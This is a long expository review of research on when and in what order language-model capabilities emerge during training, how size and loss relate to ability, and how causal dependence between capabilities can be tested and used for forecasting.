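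Short tests add noise, and several of the tasks have only 10 or 20 questions. A model that can answer 70% of such questions has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. If it stays at that level for five checkpoints, and luck at each is independent, it has about a 55% chance of scoring above the 80% threshold at least once. Requiring three successive scores above the threshold guards against counting a lucky result.

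An emergence time may also be much later than the start of learning. Barez and colleagues describe networks that gradually develop a general solution while still relying on memorised answers, so performance jumps only when the general solution takes over. Liu and colleagues think crossing a fixed threshold plausibly marks when the internal machinery for a task forms, but in these networks the emergence time is the date of the jump.

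### Composite tasks and their parts

Liu and colleagues also predicted that a composite task would not emerge before the simple tasks it combines. This was true in 54 of 76 cases (71%). In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts (a weak inversion), and in 3 it emerged before both (a strong inversion).

It is unclear what the 76 cases are. The number is twice the 38 composites, so each case might be a composite paired with one of its two parts. But a single pair can't show that a composite came before both parts. Each case might instead be a composite with both its parts. If those three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, far from the observed 71% and 4%.

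However, the 71% probably overstates the support for the prediction, because a composite counts as a success if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts or never emerges at all. Liu and colleagues report that composites involving spelling a word backwards usually scored zero throughout training. In a later analysis, they dropped tasks whose scores hardly changed, which left 26 of the 38 composites. If the 12 dropped composites make up the same share of the 76 cases as they do of the 38 composites, they account for 24 automatic successes. The prediction would then hold in only 30 of the remaining 52 cases, or 58%.

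The scoring can also make a composite task appear to emerge later than its component tasks, even if the model could combine them from the beginning. To write "RUNNING", for example, a model has to form "running" and capitalise it. If it succeeds at each step 85% of the time, independently, it passes the 80% threshold on both simple tasks but scores 72% on the composite.

The inversions may come from how Liu and colleagues built the tasks. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. In their examples, the simple version of this task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, which may be easier. Some composites also have shortcuts. One asks for the first letter of the English translation of "hola", and the answer is "h" whether or not the model translates the word. Liu and colleagues stress that the parts describe how they designed a task, not how a model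 solves it.

### Shared phases in other architectures

All of these models are transformers, the most common type of language model. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied transformers and two other types, Mamba and RWKV. They examined 1,418 checkpoints altogether, from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

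They studied how models predict words rather than when models pass tests. For each of nearly 78,000 words in natural sentences, they recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to the word. They then used regression to measure how closely this probability followed three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence so far.

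Every model went through the same three phases. In the first, its predictions depended increasingly on how common each word was. In the second, word frequency mattered less and the preceding four words mattered more. In the third, both influences began to stabilise. A model in the first phase might continue "in the middle of the" with any common word, while a model in the second would be more likely to choose "night".

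Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves, six of each type. From the 80th training step onwards, these models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between different types. This suggests that the early phases come mainly from the task of predicting text rather than from a particular design. But the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for these types covers only early development.

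The phases are also very different from the capabilities people usually rank. The three quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation in predictions at the peak of the first phase, but much less later, especially in the largest Pythia models, which by then outperformed smaller models on ordinary benchmarks. The most regular part of the models' shared history therefore ends before most of the abilities on a capability scale appear.

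### Plain facts and false beliefs

The order is less regular for a more complex ability. In the false-belief experiments of Rivière and colleagues, models generally learned plain facts about a story before characters' false beliefs, but the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters did not learn all the facts that seem necessary.

In these stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, in some versions while the first is away. To know that the first character is mistaken, a reader apparently has to remember who put the object in its original place. When asked who that was, the model tended throughout pretraining to name the character who moved the object later, even as it got better at predicting where the first character would look. If remembering who did what is part of understanding false beliefs, this is an inversion like those among the composite tasks.

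One explanation is that the model relied partly on the wording. Verbs such as "thinks" made it more likely to choose the object's original location, even when the character had seen the object move. Late in pretraining, its accuracy fell suddenly on stories where the character's belief was true and the question used such a verb. An emergence time would not show this drop because it marks only the first success.

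Rivière and colleagues also cite a study by Kouwenhoven's group, which found that OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it learned to handle false beliefs. A broad ordering like this seems more dependable than an ordering of a complex ability and its apparent parts.

### Whether size can stand in for training time

Few developers publish checkpoints, so researchers often have only finished models of different sizes. If a small finished model behaved like an early checkpoint of a large one, researchers could use small models to reconstruct the large model's training history.

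*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) provides the best early evidence for this. It studied six models from Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and all trained on the same text. It compared models by perplexity, which rises and falls with pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token (piece of text). A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

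OPT checkpoints with the same perplexity had about the same average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. Larger models did better after the same number of tokens, while smaller models, except the smallest, did better after the same amount of training compute. A small, fully trained OPT model therefore resembles the checkpoint at which a larger one reached the same perplexity, after fewer tokens.

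Xia and colleagues also generated text by favouring tokens to which the 125-million-parameter model gave a high probability and a 30-billion-parameter model gave a low one. The result was mostly grammatical but odd, such as a story in which someone goes to bed and then finds herself still asleep in the middle of the night. Early in training, the probability of such text rose in all the models. It later fell in the larger ones, but not in the smallest. In this respect, the smallest model looks like a larger one that stopped training early, though the match is not exact, because the probabilities from models with equal perplexity differed more on this text than on other text.

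In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) confirmed the main result in a more controlled setting. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curves, as did the results of 28 smaller training runs that differed in size and length.

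The two studies disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly. Xia and colleagues picked out tasks on which scores jump between one finished model and the next larger one, and found that performance on these tasks grew smoothly during training. This suggests that comparing only finished models can make gradual learning look like separate stages, because there are no models in between. Du and colleagues found that on four harder tests, including school mathematics problems, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. To check whether marking answers right or wrong had caused this pattern, they also measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer on two of these tests, and the sharp change remained. The difference may lie in the tasks, since these four were much harder than the other eight.

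The results of Liu and colleagues are another check on size. The table below averages their correlations for models above and below 7 billion parameters:

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both have at least 7 billion parameters | 15 | 0.88 |
| Both are smaller | 6 | 0.82 |
| One large and one small | 24 | 0.77 |

Similar size sometimes matters more than a shared family. The learning order of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model has a correlation of 0.92 with that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.72 with that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Large and small models still learn in broadly the same order, but a small model's order is a weaker guide to the details of a large one's. Some of the difference may come from tasks that only the large models learned, since these are ranked last for the small models.

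Michaelov and colleagues also found a mixed pattern. By the end of training, small models followed the preceding four words about as closely as large ones did, a feature of later development, but they stayed closer to simple word frequency, a feature of earlier development. An early checkpoint of a large model would stay close to word frequency without yet following the preceding four words as closely, so the finished small model doesn't match any one stage of the large model's training.

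Models also go through the phases at different points in training. Larger models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones in the Pythia family, but later in another set of models based on GPT-2. Models trained on one collection of web text needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained about a quarter as many tokens. A researcher who knows that two models went through the same phases therefore can't tell from their sizes when each one did.

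### Where equal loss stops meaning equal ability

Both studies of loss kept the training data fixed. Xia and colleagues warn that the relation could be less clear between models trained on different text. They cite an earlier study by Shin and colleagues that found no such relation across different text collections, although it covered only four tasks.

Loss is an average over all the training text, so the relation between loss and test performance can fail when models are trained on different data. Suppose a developer removes all the chemistry from a huge collection of text, much as O'Brien's group removed text about biological hazards. Chemistry may be too small a part of the text to change the model's average loss much, but the model would fail a chemistry test. A model with the same loss that had seen the chemistry might pass.

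Losses from different models may not be comparable. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and long tokens are harder to predict than short ones, so two equally capable models can have different average losses per token. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 applies to their own text and tokens, so other developers can't use it as a general milestone.

They did find similar curves when they used published results for Meta's LLaMA models, except for the largest, which has 65 billion parameters. Early in training, it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that Meta's smoothing of the curves may explain this, but they couldn't check without the checkpoints. But Liu and colleagues cite three later papers, from 2025 and 2026, to support the view that total loss doesn't directly track performance on particular tasks.

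Training after pretraining also complicates comparisons of finished models, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change what a model does even though they don't train it to predict ordinary text better. For example, fine-tuning improved the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on some of the false-belief stories, so two variants of that model can have the same pretraining loss but different abilities.

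Reinforcement learning probably has a larger effect on reasoning models, which rely heavily on it and follow the steeper trend that Epoch AI found. The studies of OPT and of Du and colleagues' models cover only pretraining, so they aren't evidence that a finished reasoning model resembles any pretraining checkpoint. If one finished model has had much more reinforcement learning than another, we can't infer a difference in size or loss from the difference in their scores.

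### Child-like stages and skills learned in parallel

Research comparing language models with children shows that studying only finished models can miss how abilities develop during training. *From Babbling to Fluency* (2024) looks for stages of human language acquisition by comparing finished models. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) instead trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model, differing only in random seed, and tested each one every 100 training steps.

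Evanson and colleagues used 96 tests of language, most of which check whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. The models learned to do better than guessing on 64 of them. For each model, they ranked these 64 tests by the number of training steps it needed to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.743. The threshold is relative to each model's final accuracy, but this causes less trouble here than in the comparisons of Liu and colleagues, because copies of one model trained on the same text should have similar final scores.

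Three of the tests matched stages that an earlier study had found in 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged between 18 months and 6 years. The children first produced simple sentences, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". In 46 of the 48 models, the skills measured by these tests emerged in the same order as in the children. If the order were random, about eight models would have matched.

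The models learned the skills in parallel, at different speeds, rather than finishing one stage before beginning the next. Evanson and colleagues divided the 64 tests into those learned early, in the middle and late. In all three groups, 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 training steps.

Emergence times can't distinguish these two kinds of learning. In the following invented example, a simple skill develops in the same way in two models. One model begins the hard skill only after it has passed the simple one, while the other works on both from the start. A score of 50% is guessing, and 80% is a pass:

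| Share of training completed | Simple skill, both models | Hard skill, learned in sequence | Hard skill, learned in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 82% | 50% | 64% |
| 60% | 90% | 65% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% | 81% | 81% |

Both models pass the test of the simple skill at 30% of training and the test of the hard one at 90%. A study of the two finished models would have only the last row, in which they are identical. Adding weaker finished models would give more rows, but each from a different model. If the weaker models scored 64% on the hard skill, that would suggest parallel learning only if weak finished models resemble early checkpoints of strong ones, and the comparison was meant to test that assumption.

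The order also can't show why one skill comes first or whether the later skills need the earlier ones. Evanson and colleagues point out that simple sentences are both more common in text and less complex than nested ones, and their experiment doesn't separate the effects of frequency and complexity.

A model may even pass the test for a stage without having the ability that defines that stage. The tests matched to the children's stages check whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", the subject and the noun nearer the verb are both singular, so a model can choose "is" by matching the verb to the wrong noun. When Evanson and colleagues used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number, the 48 models did no better than guessing on the test for relative clauses. A larger GPT-2 model, trained on far more text, scored above 75% on the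 same kind of sentence. On the original mixture of sentences, the 48 models and the larger one would all have passed and seemed to be at the third stage.

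## Testing whether one capability depends on another

Scores alone rarely justify concluding that one capability builds on another, even when one regularly comes before the other or the two rise together across many models. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which capability affects the other, or whether either does. To find out, researchers have to rule out common causes and look for some asymmetry in the data. Better still, they can change one capability by training and see whether the other changes.

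### Two base models and a reversed correlation

A confounder is a common cause that makes two capabilities rise together although neither produces the other. The most obvious one among fine-tuned models is the base model. Here are invented scores for six variants of two base models:

| Base model | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 34 |
| X | 42 | 32 |
| X | 44 | 30 |
| Y | 60 | 54 |
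| Y | 62 | 52 |
| Y | 64 | 50 |

Across all six variants, the correlation between A and B is 0.95, and each extra point on A goes with about 0.95 more points on B. Within each base model, however, each extra point on A goes with one fewer point on B. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Y had better pretraining than X, which raised both scores, while fine-tuning raised one score and lowered the other. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation and tuned a model for A to improve B would make B worse.

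The simplest remedy is to subtract from each variant's score the average score of all variants of the same base model. This leaves only the differences that arose after pretraining, but it requires knowing which base model each variant came from.

The same pattern appears, in a milder form, in real scores. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores that Kearns also used. Variants of stronger base models tended to do better on all six of its benchmarks. But after adjusting for pretraining compute, they estimated that fine-tuning raised scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 13.9 points on average and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 4.4. They warn that these are true effects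 only if people fine-tune different base models in comparable ways. If people who care about mathematics prefer to start from Alibaba's Qwen models, for instance, comparing Qwen with Meta's Llama mixes the effects of the base model and the fine-tuning.

Model size is another common cause. Kearns points out that human populations have no equivalent of the scaling laws that link a language model's size to its performance, so the factor models psychologists developed for people do not account for size. Release date can be a third. Jin and colleagues found that the pattern of scores differed sharply between models uploaded in 2023 and those uploaded in 2024, and they cite earlier work arguing that developers began training more on test-like tasks around then.

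Comparing variants of one base model removes the confounders that come from pretraining, but not those from fine-tuning. If a popular tuning dataset contains both mathematics problems and instruction-following exercises, the variants tuned on it will improve at both, so the two abilities will rise together even among variants of the same base model.

### What can break the tie

Suppose A and B are both on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. At least three models fit:

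- A affects B: B = 0.6A + 0.8 × noise
- B affects A: A = 0.6B + 0.8 × noise
- A hidden cause H affects both: A = 0.77H + 0.63 × noise, and B = 0.77H + 0.63 × separate noise

If all the variation follows a normal distribution, the three models produce exactly the same pattern of scores, so comparing more systems would not help distinguish them.

Variation that is not normal can reveal a direction. Suppose that A is either 40 or 60, and that B equals A plus or minus 10, with all four combinations equally common:

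| A | B | Error when predicting B from A | Error when predicting A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | +10 | −10 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | +10 |
| 60 | 70 | +10 | 0 |

The best line for predicting B from A is B = A, which misses by 10 whatever A is. The best line in the other direction is A = 25 + 0.5B, which is exactly right when B is 30 or 70 but misses by 10 when B is 50. If B came first and A were B's effect plus unrelated noise, we would not expect the noise to disappear at the extremes, so these scores favour A as the cause. This argument assumes that A and B have no hidden common cause. It can also mislead when models score near the top or bottom of a test, because scores bunch together there for reasons unrelated to whether one capability causes the other.

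Comparing several groups of models can also help if the effect is stronger in some groups than in others. Suppose each point of A adds half a point to B among variants of X, and a full point among variants of Y. The independent ingredients of the scores are then A and B − 0.5A in the first group, and A and B − A in the second. Both groups share the ingredient A, which identifies A as the cause. If B were the cause, they would share B instead. If the effect were equally strong in every group, the groups would share both ingredients, and comparing them would add nothing.

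An experiment relies less on such assumptions. Researchers train a model to improve A, check whether B changes, and then do the reverse.

### A three-step graph from leaderboard scores

Jin and colleagues used both statistical clues. Besides IFEval and MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics), GPQA and MuSR (which requires several steps of reasoning about a text). The researchers inferred the base models of 3,360 entries, about three quarters of the total, from names, architectures and parameter counts.

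Three principal components captured about 97% of the variation across the leaderboard. But when Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the eight most common base models, only five gave roughly the same three components, so they set aside the other three: Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

They then made two assumptions about the rest. The first is that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. The second is that the capabilities affect one another in a fixed order without loops, though the strength of these effects can differ between base models.

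Their method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, looks for capabilities that fit these assumptions. It begins with independent component analysis, an established technique for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by several microphones. Applied to the variants of one base model, the technique finds unrelated sources of variation and a way to calculate each one from the benchmark scores. It works only if the sources are not normally distributed.

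Next, the method compares the recipes between base models. As in the example of X and Y, the first capability in the order should have the same recipe in every base model. The recipe for the second differs because it also includes some of the first, in varying amounts. Once the method removes that part, the rest should match across base models. The recipe for the third should also match once the method removes the parts due to the first two.

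Independent component analysis doesn't show which source in one base model corresponds to which in another, so the method tries every matching (6⁴ = 1,296 for three sources and four base models). It keeps the one with the lowest inexactness score, which is zero if the recovered sources are completely independent. The researchers got their lowest score, 0.04, by also leaving out Qwen2-7B. The final analysis covers variants of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and Jin and colleagues restrict their causal conclusions to those four base models.

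The first of the three factors corresponds mostly to BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, the second to IFEval, and the third almost exactly to MATH Level 5. Jin and colleagues call them general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematical reasoning. They conclude that general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematical reasoning. This seems plausible, since a model has to understand language before it can follow instructions, and has to follow instructions to answer a mathematics problem in the required form.

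### How much of the graph the data determine

The names of the factors are less reliable than they look. The formula for the instruction-following factor gives IFEval a weight of 0.93, but it also gives MATH Level 5 a weight of 0.77. A model that gained 10 points on MATH Level 5 and nothing else would therefore gain 7.7 points on this factor. An arrow from the factor to mathematics doesn't quite represent the effect of following instructions.

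The strengths of the arrows also depend on how the researchers define the factors. In the published graph, each unit of general reasoning adds 2.76 units of instruction following for variants of Llama-3-8B, 1.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.00 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.70 for Qwen2.5-14B. If we instead define the second factor as instruction following minus twice general reasoning, and adjust the benchmark weights to match, the predictions stay the same but the four effects become 0.76, −0.48, 0 and −0.30.

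Jin and colleagues prove that their method can't distinguish between definitions like these. They chose the mixtures that best matched a single benchmark. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but the close match is partly a result of that choice. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) tests a related method on generated stories. This method has the same limit, because it can only narrow the hidden features and the arrows between them to a set of equivalent answers. The paper therefore matches the features to the background, condition and ending of each story afterwards.

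The method also always returns an order, because it assumes that every pair of factors has a causal link. Jin and colleagues call this assumption restrictive and note that two factors could be correlated without either affecting the other. In their analysis of mathematics questions at three school levels, the method put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order they describe as counterintuitive. Yet the inexactness score was 0.02, better than for the main result. A low score means that a causal model of this form fits the data well, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible order.

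Badly tuned models may account for part of the apparent effect of general reasoning on instruction following. Some variants on the leaderboard score lower on average than their base model, and a botched training run can damage both abilities together, which would look like an effect of one on the other. When Jin and colleagues removed these variants, the same three factors appeared in the same order, but the effect fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B. The causal model also fitted less well. The filtered results aren't necessarily more accurate, because a variant that is weak at reasoning stays in the sample only if it is strong enough at something else to keep its average up. This can create a negative correlation or hide a positive one.

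Jin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The second and third factors kept their meaning, but the first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off, with positive weights on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro and negative weights on IFEval and mathematics. The researchers explain that two different recipes were nearly constant across base models, so small errors could determine which one became the first factor. The two added models also had fewer variants (65 and 94) than the original four, which had more than 150 each.

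A 2025 blog post with the same title concludes that the link from general reasoning to instruction following is sensitive to the choice of base models, while the link from instruction following to mathematics is more robust. That seems right, but four of the six base models were the original ones, so the check is a test of stability rather than an independent replication.

### Tuning on instructions and testing on mathematics

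The link from instruction following to mathematics is also the one that Jin and colleagues tested directly. They fine-tuned four base models on roughly 500 instructions from IFEval. The dataset contains no model answers, so they had GPT-4 write them. The scores before and after tuning were:

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH Level 5 before | MATH Level 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
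| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

The two Qwen models gained 5 and 3 points in mathematics. Llama gained nothing and Gemma lost a point, although both improved far more on IFEval. The paper calls the improvement in mathematics substantial, but that describes the Qwen models at most. The difference between Qwen and Llama is consistent with the graph, which had shown a stronger link from instruction following to mathematics for Qwen than for Llama. Gemma was not used to build the graph, so its result doesn't contradict the graph, but it does show that the effect is not general.

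Chance could account for some of these changes. On a test of a thousand questions, the difference between two scores near 25% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of 5 points is probably real, but a gain of 3 could easily be luck. Jin and colleagues give only one result per model after tuning, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. The large gains on IFEval may also come partly from memorisation, since the training data included instructions from the test itself.

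Even when a model's score on a mathematics test really rises, the model may not have become better at mathematics. A program usually marks such tests by looking for the final answer in a set form, so a model can solve a problem and still get no credit. Suppose that Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 28% of the problems but wrote 18% of its correct answers in a form that the program rejected. It would score 23%. Tuning that only taught it to write answers in the accepted form would raise its score to 28%, the same gain as in the experiment.

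Jin and colleagues also think instruction following matters, because mathematics problems require models to read the question correctly and format the answer correctly. They warn that gains on MATH may partly reflect better instruction following rather than better reasoning. The experiment makes this plausible, because five hundred general instructions are unlikely to teach competition mathematics. The models are also unlikely to have learned to write longer solutions, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short and leave out explanations.

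Formatting would also explain why Llama gained nothing. If Llama also lost 18% of its correct answers to formatting errors, it could solve about 6% of the problems, and fixing the format would add only one point. Formatting explains Gemma's result less easily, because Gemma started at 13% and would have gained about three points unless it was already formatting its answers correctly.

Researchers could check the source of the gain by having people grade the answers from before and after tuning, ignoring the format. If the gain disappeared, it came from presentation. They could also tune a second copy of each model on 500 short GPT-4 answers that don't involve exact instructions, which would show whether tuning on any short GPT-4 answers has the same effect. Jin and colleagues report neither test.

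The experiment also tests only one direction. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether training on mathematics improves instruction following, because such training often makes a model forget other skills, which would make the result hard to interpret. They tuned on BIG-Bench Hard to improve general reasoning, but scores on that benchmark barely changed. The experiments therefore give some support to the second arrow in the graph, from two related models, and none to the first.

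### Needed, helpful or easier

Even if the gain in mathematics was real, it wouldn't show that mathematics needs instruction following. Qwen2.5-7B before tuning scored higher on hard mathematics than Llama-3-8B after tuning (23% against 5%), despite scoring lower on IFEval (33% against 50%). Following instructions better may still help a model that can already do some mathematics.

"A comes before B" can mean that A is needed for B, that A is helpful to B, or only that A is easier. Suppose that a model always learns A after 40 billion tokens of training. These invented results show how withholding the training data for A would tell the three cases apart:

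| Relation of A to B | Tokens to learn B with data for A | Tokens to learn B without it |
|---|---|---|
| A is only easier | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| A is helpful | 100 billion | 150 billion |
| A is needed | 100 billion | B still absent after 1,000 billion |

When the data for A is included, A comes first by the same margin in all three rows, so no number of ordinary training runs would distinguish them.

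Researchers running such an experiment should replace the missing data with neutral text so that the model doesn't get less training. They also have to check that the model lacks A, since it may learn A from other text. They can conclude that B needs A only for the range of training they tried, because a model without A that hasn't learned B after a trillion tokens might still learn it after two trillion, or from better examples.

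Even for composite tasks, it is safer to test for dependence than to assume it, because Liu and colleagues found that some composite tasks emerged before their component tasks.

### Adding and withholding training data

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes early experiments that measured whether learning one skill helps a model learn another. The researchers drew graphs of skills, with an arrow from A to B if they could replace half of the examples of B with examples of A without increasing the total number of examples the model needed to learn B. They called A a prerequisite of B, but their definition only requires A to be helpful for learning B.

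One test used logic puzzles made of chained clues. For example, r is 1, y is the opposite of r, and b is the opposite of y. Finding r takes one step, y takes two and b takes three. One model, with 125 million parameters, was trained on an equal mixture of the three kinds of question, and another was trained only on three-step questions. The first reached a set level of error on three-step questions in 35.9% fewer training steps. Because only a third of its examples were three-step questions, it needed about 21% as many of those as the second model did.

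The easier questions clearly helped, but they weren't necessary, because the model that never saw them reached the same level. That model may still have needed the easier skills. Withholding examples of a skill doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning it, and this one may have learned from the harder questions to work out r and y on the way to b.

Practising a skill can help a model learn a task that does not logically require it. To find the ones digit of a sum, for example, a model needs only the ones digits of the two numbers. Yet a model that practised both the tens and ones digits of sums learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than a model that practised only the ones digit. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the tens digit is therefore a prerequisite of the ones digit, although in arithmetic the tens digit depends on the ones digit.

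They also found that training on related skills can help a model learn an ordinary language task. One model was trained on equal parts of four tasks: writing questions and answering questions, each in Spanish and English. Its error at writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task for the same number of steps, even though it had seen only a quarter as many examples of the task.

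These graphs don't necessarily give an order, since two skills can help each other. Whether an order appears depends on how the researchers divide the data into skills. When they treated each type of instruction in the Alpaca dataset as a skill, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present, so nearly every skill helped every other. When they divided a collection of legal texts by source, only 3.9% of the possible arrows were present. Dividing a third dataset, Natural Instructions, by task category gave 42.7%, and only a graph with an intermediate share of arrows like this one suggests a useful sequence for training.

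Chen and colleagues used the arrows to choose training data. A 3-billion-parameter model did better after training on 1 billion tokens chosen this way than on 3 billion drawn evenly from the available sources. The helpful links therefore have practical value, at least at that scale.

More recent experiments often use synthetic text so that researchers can control which skills a model has seen. *CurLL* follows human development from ages 5 to 10 in five stages, with 32 broad skills, 128 narrower ones and a 23.4-billion-token synthetic dataset. Its designers specified which skills are prerequisites for others. These links are only hypotheses about models, so the researchers tested them by training a 135-million-parameter model on single stages, on all the stages together and on the stages in sequence. If the model learns the fifth stage faster after the first four than from scratch, the earlier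 stages are helpful. If it can't learn the fifth stage alone, they may be needed. Training in sequence can also make a model forget, so researchers would have to test the earlier skills when the later one appears, not only at the end.

Adding training data can also show that progress from easy to hard tasks depends on something other than the easy tasks. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* sorts problems from a 2024 mathematics competition into four levels of difficulty and examines what models must learn from fine-tuning to move up a level. To get from the easy level to the medium one, models had to adopt the reasoning style of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through problems at length. This suggests that they needed a different way of working. A snapshot showing that models solve easy problems before medium ones might instead suggest that they needed more practice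 on the easy ones.

The most direct test of whether one capability depends on another would be to withhold the data that teaches the other from a full pretraining run. The filtering experiment by O'Brien's group shows that this is possible, although it tested only whether the models would lack the targeted knowledge. To test dependence, researchers would also have to measure the capability thought to depend on that knowledge and make sure that the filter hadn't removed examples of it, which is difficult when the same documents teach both.

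## Using an inferred order to predict what comes next

A forecast can succeed even if nobody knows whether one capability depends on another, as long as the pattern among existing systems holds for the next system. Researchers use such patterns to predict a stronger system's scores from those of weaker systems. They also treat one capability as a warning that another is near, which is harder because the warning has to come in time.

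### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues tried to predict how well models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. They summarised the ordinary scores as three principal components and fitted this curve to the weaker models:

predicted accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on the three components, and σ is the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues also use. The weights β and the constant α are fitted. The researchers then put a stronger model's positions into the formula and compared the predicted score with the model's actual score.

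One experiment used AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test whether a model can complete tasks that take many actions. The researchers held back the top 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). A curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted the held-back models' scores. It relied heavily on scores from a programming benchmark, which suggests that programming skill is a good predictor of performance on these tasks.

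That success consists of three scores from two models. The forecast also used GPT-4's own results on cheap, ordinary benchmarks to predict results on an expensive test, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed. To forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, a researcher would first have to estimate its positions on the components, for example from its planned training compute, which adds another source of error.

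A second experiment covered four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent because performance seemed to jump from near guessing to high accuracy as models grew. The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models with more. The curve often predicted where performance would rise sharply, even when the weaker models were only slightly better than guessing. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues argue that a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump if a study has only about five models spread over a wide range of sizes.

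For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed a benchmark of school mathematics problems from the inputs. Both changes made the forecast harder, but making them meant choosing part of the test after seeing the data. The split also put the smallest Llama 2 model in the fitting set and the larger ones in the test set, so the results don't show how well the curve works for an unfamiliar model family.

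The researchers guarded against some of these problems by publishing their fitted equations in May 2024 and then testing them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. But the test only included models collected by 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

Ruan and colleagues predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out its reasoning, would help stronger models. They could do this because they had tested weak models with and without it. They had no comparable results from weak models trained to reason at length, and they list fine-tuning and using more computation at answer time as subjects for future work.

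### Forecasts that reach the reasoning models

Ho and colleagues started one forecast of the capability frontier in October 2024, as reasoning models were arriving, because they considered this about the worst possible time to forecast from. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how far off a forecast could be. Before April 2024, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year. Extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 in June 2024, gives 2.22 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. The error of 0.43 units equals nearly 15 months of progress at the old rate. This is a little unfair to a forecaster, since they found the April break with hindsight, but it shows the danger of assuming that developers will keep using the same methods.

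Predicting one of a new model's scores from another should be less affected by such a change, because the forecast uses the model's own results. These predictions can still be inaccurate, as the formula for time horizons was for o3 and Claude Opus 4.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a boundary that only a small share of models should exceed, using earlier generations, and tested it on later ones. If 5% of models should exceed the boundary and 6% of later models do, the coverage error is one percentage point.

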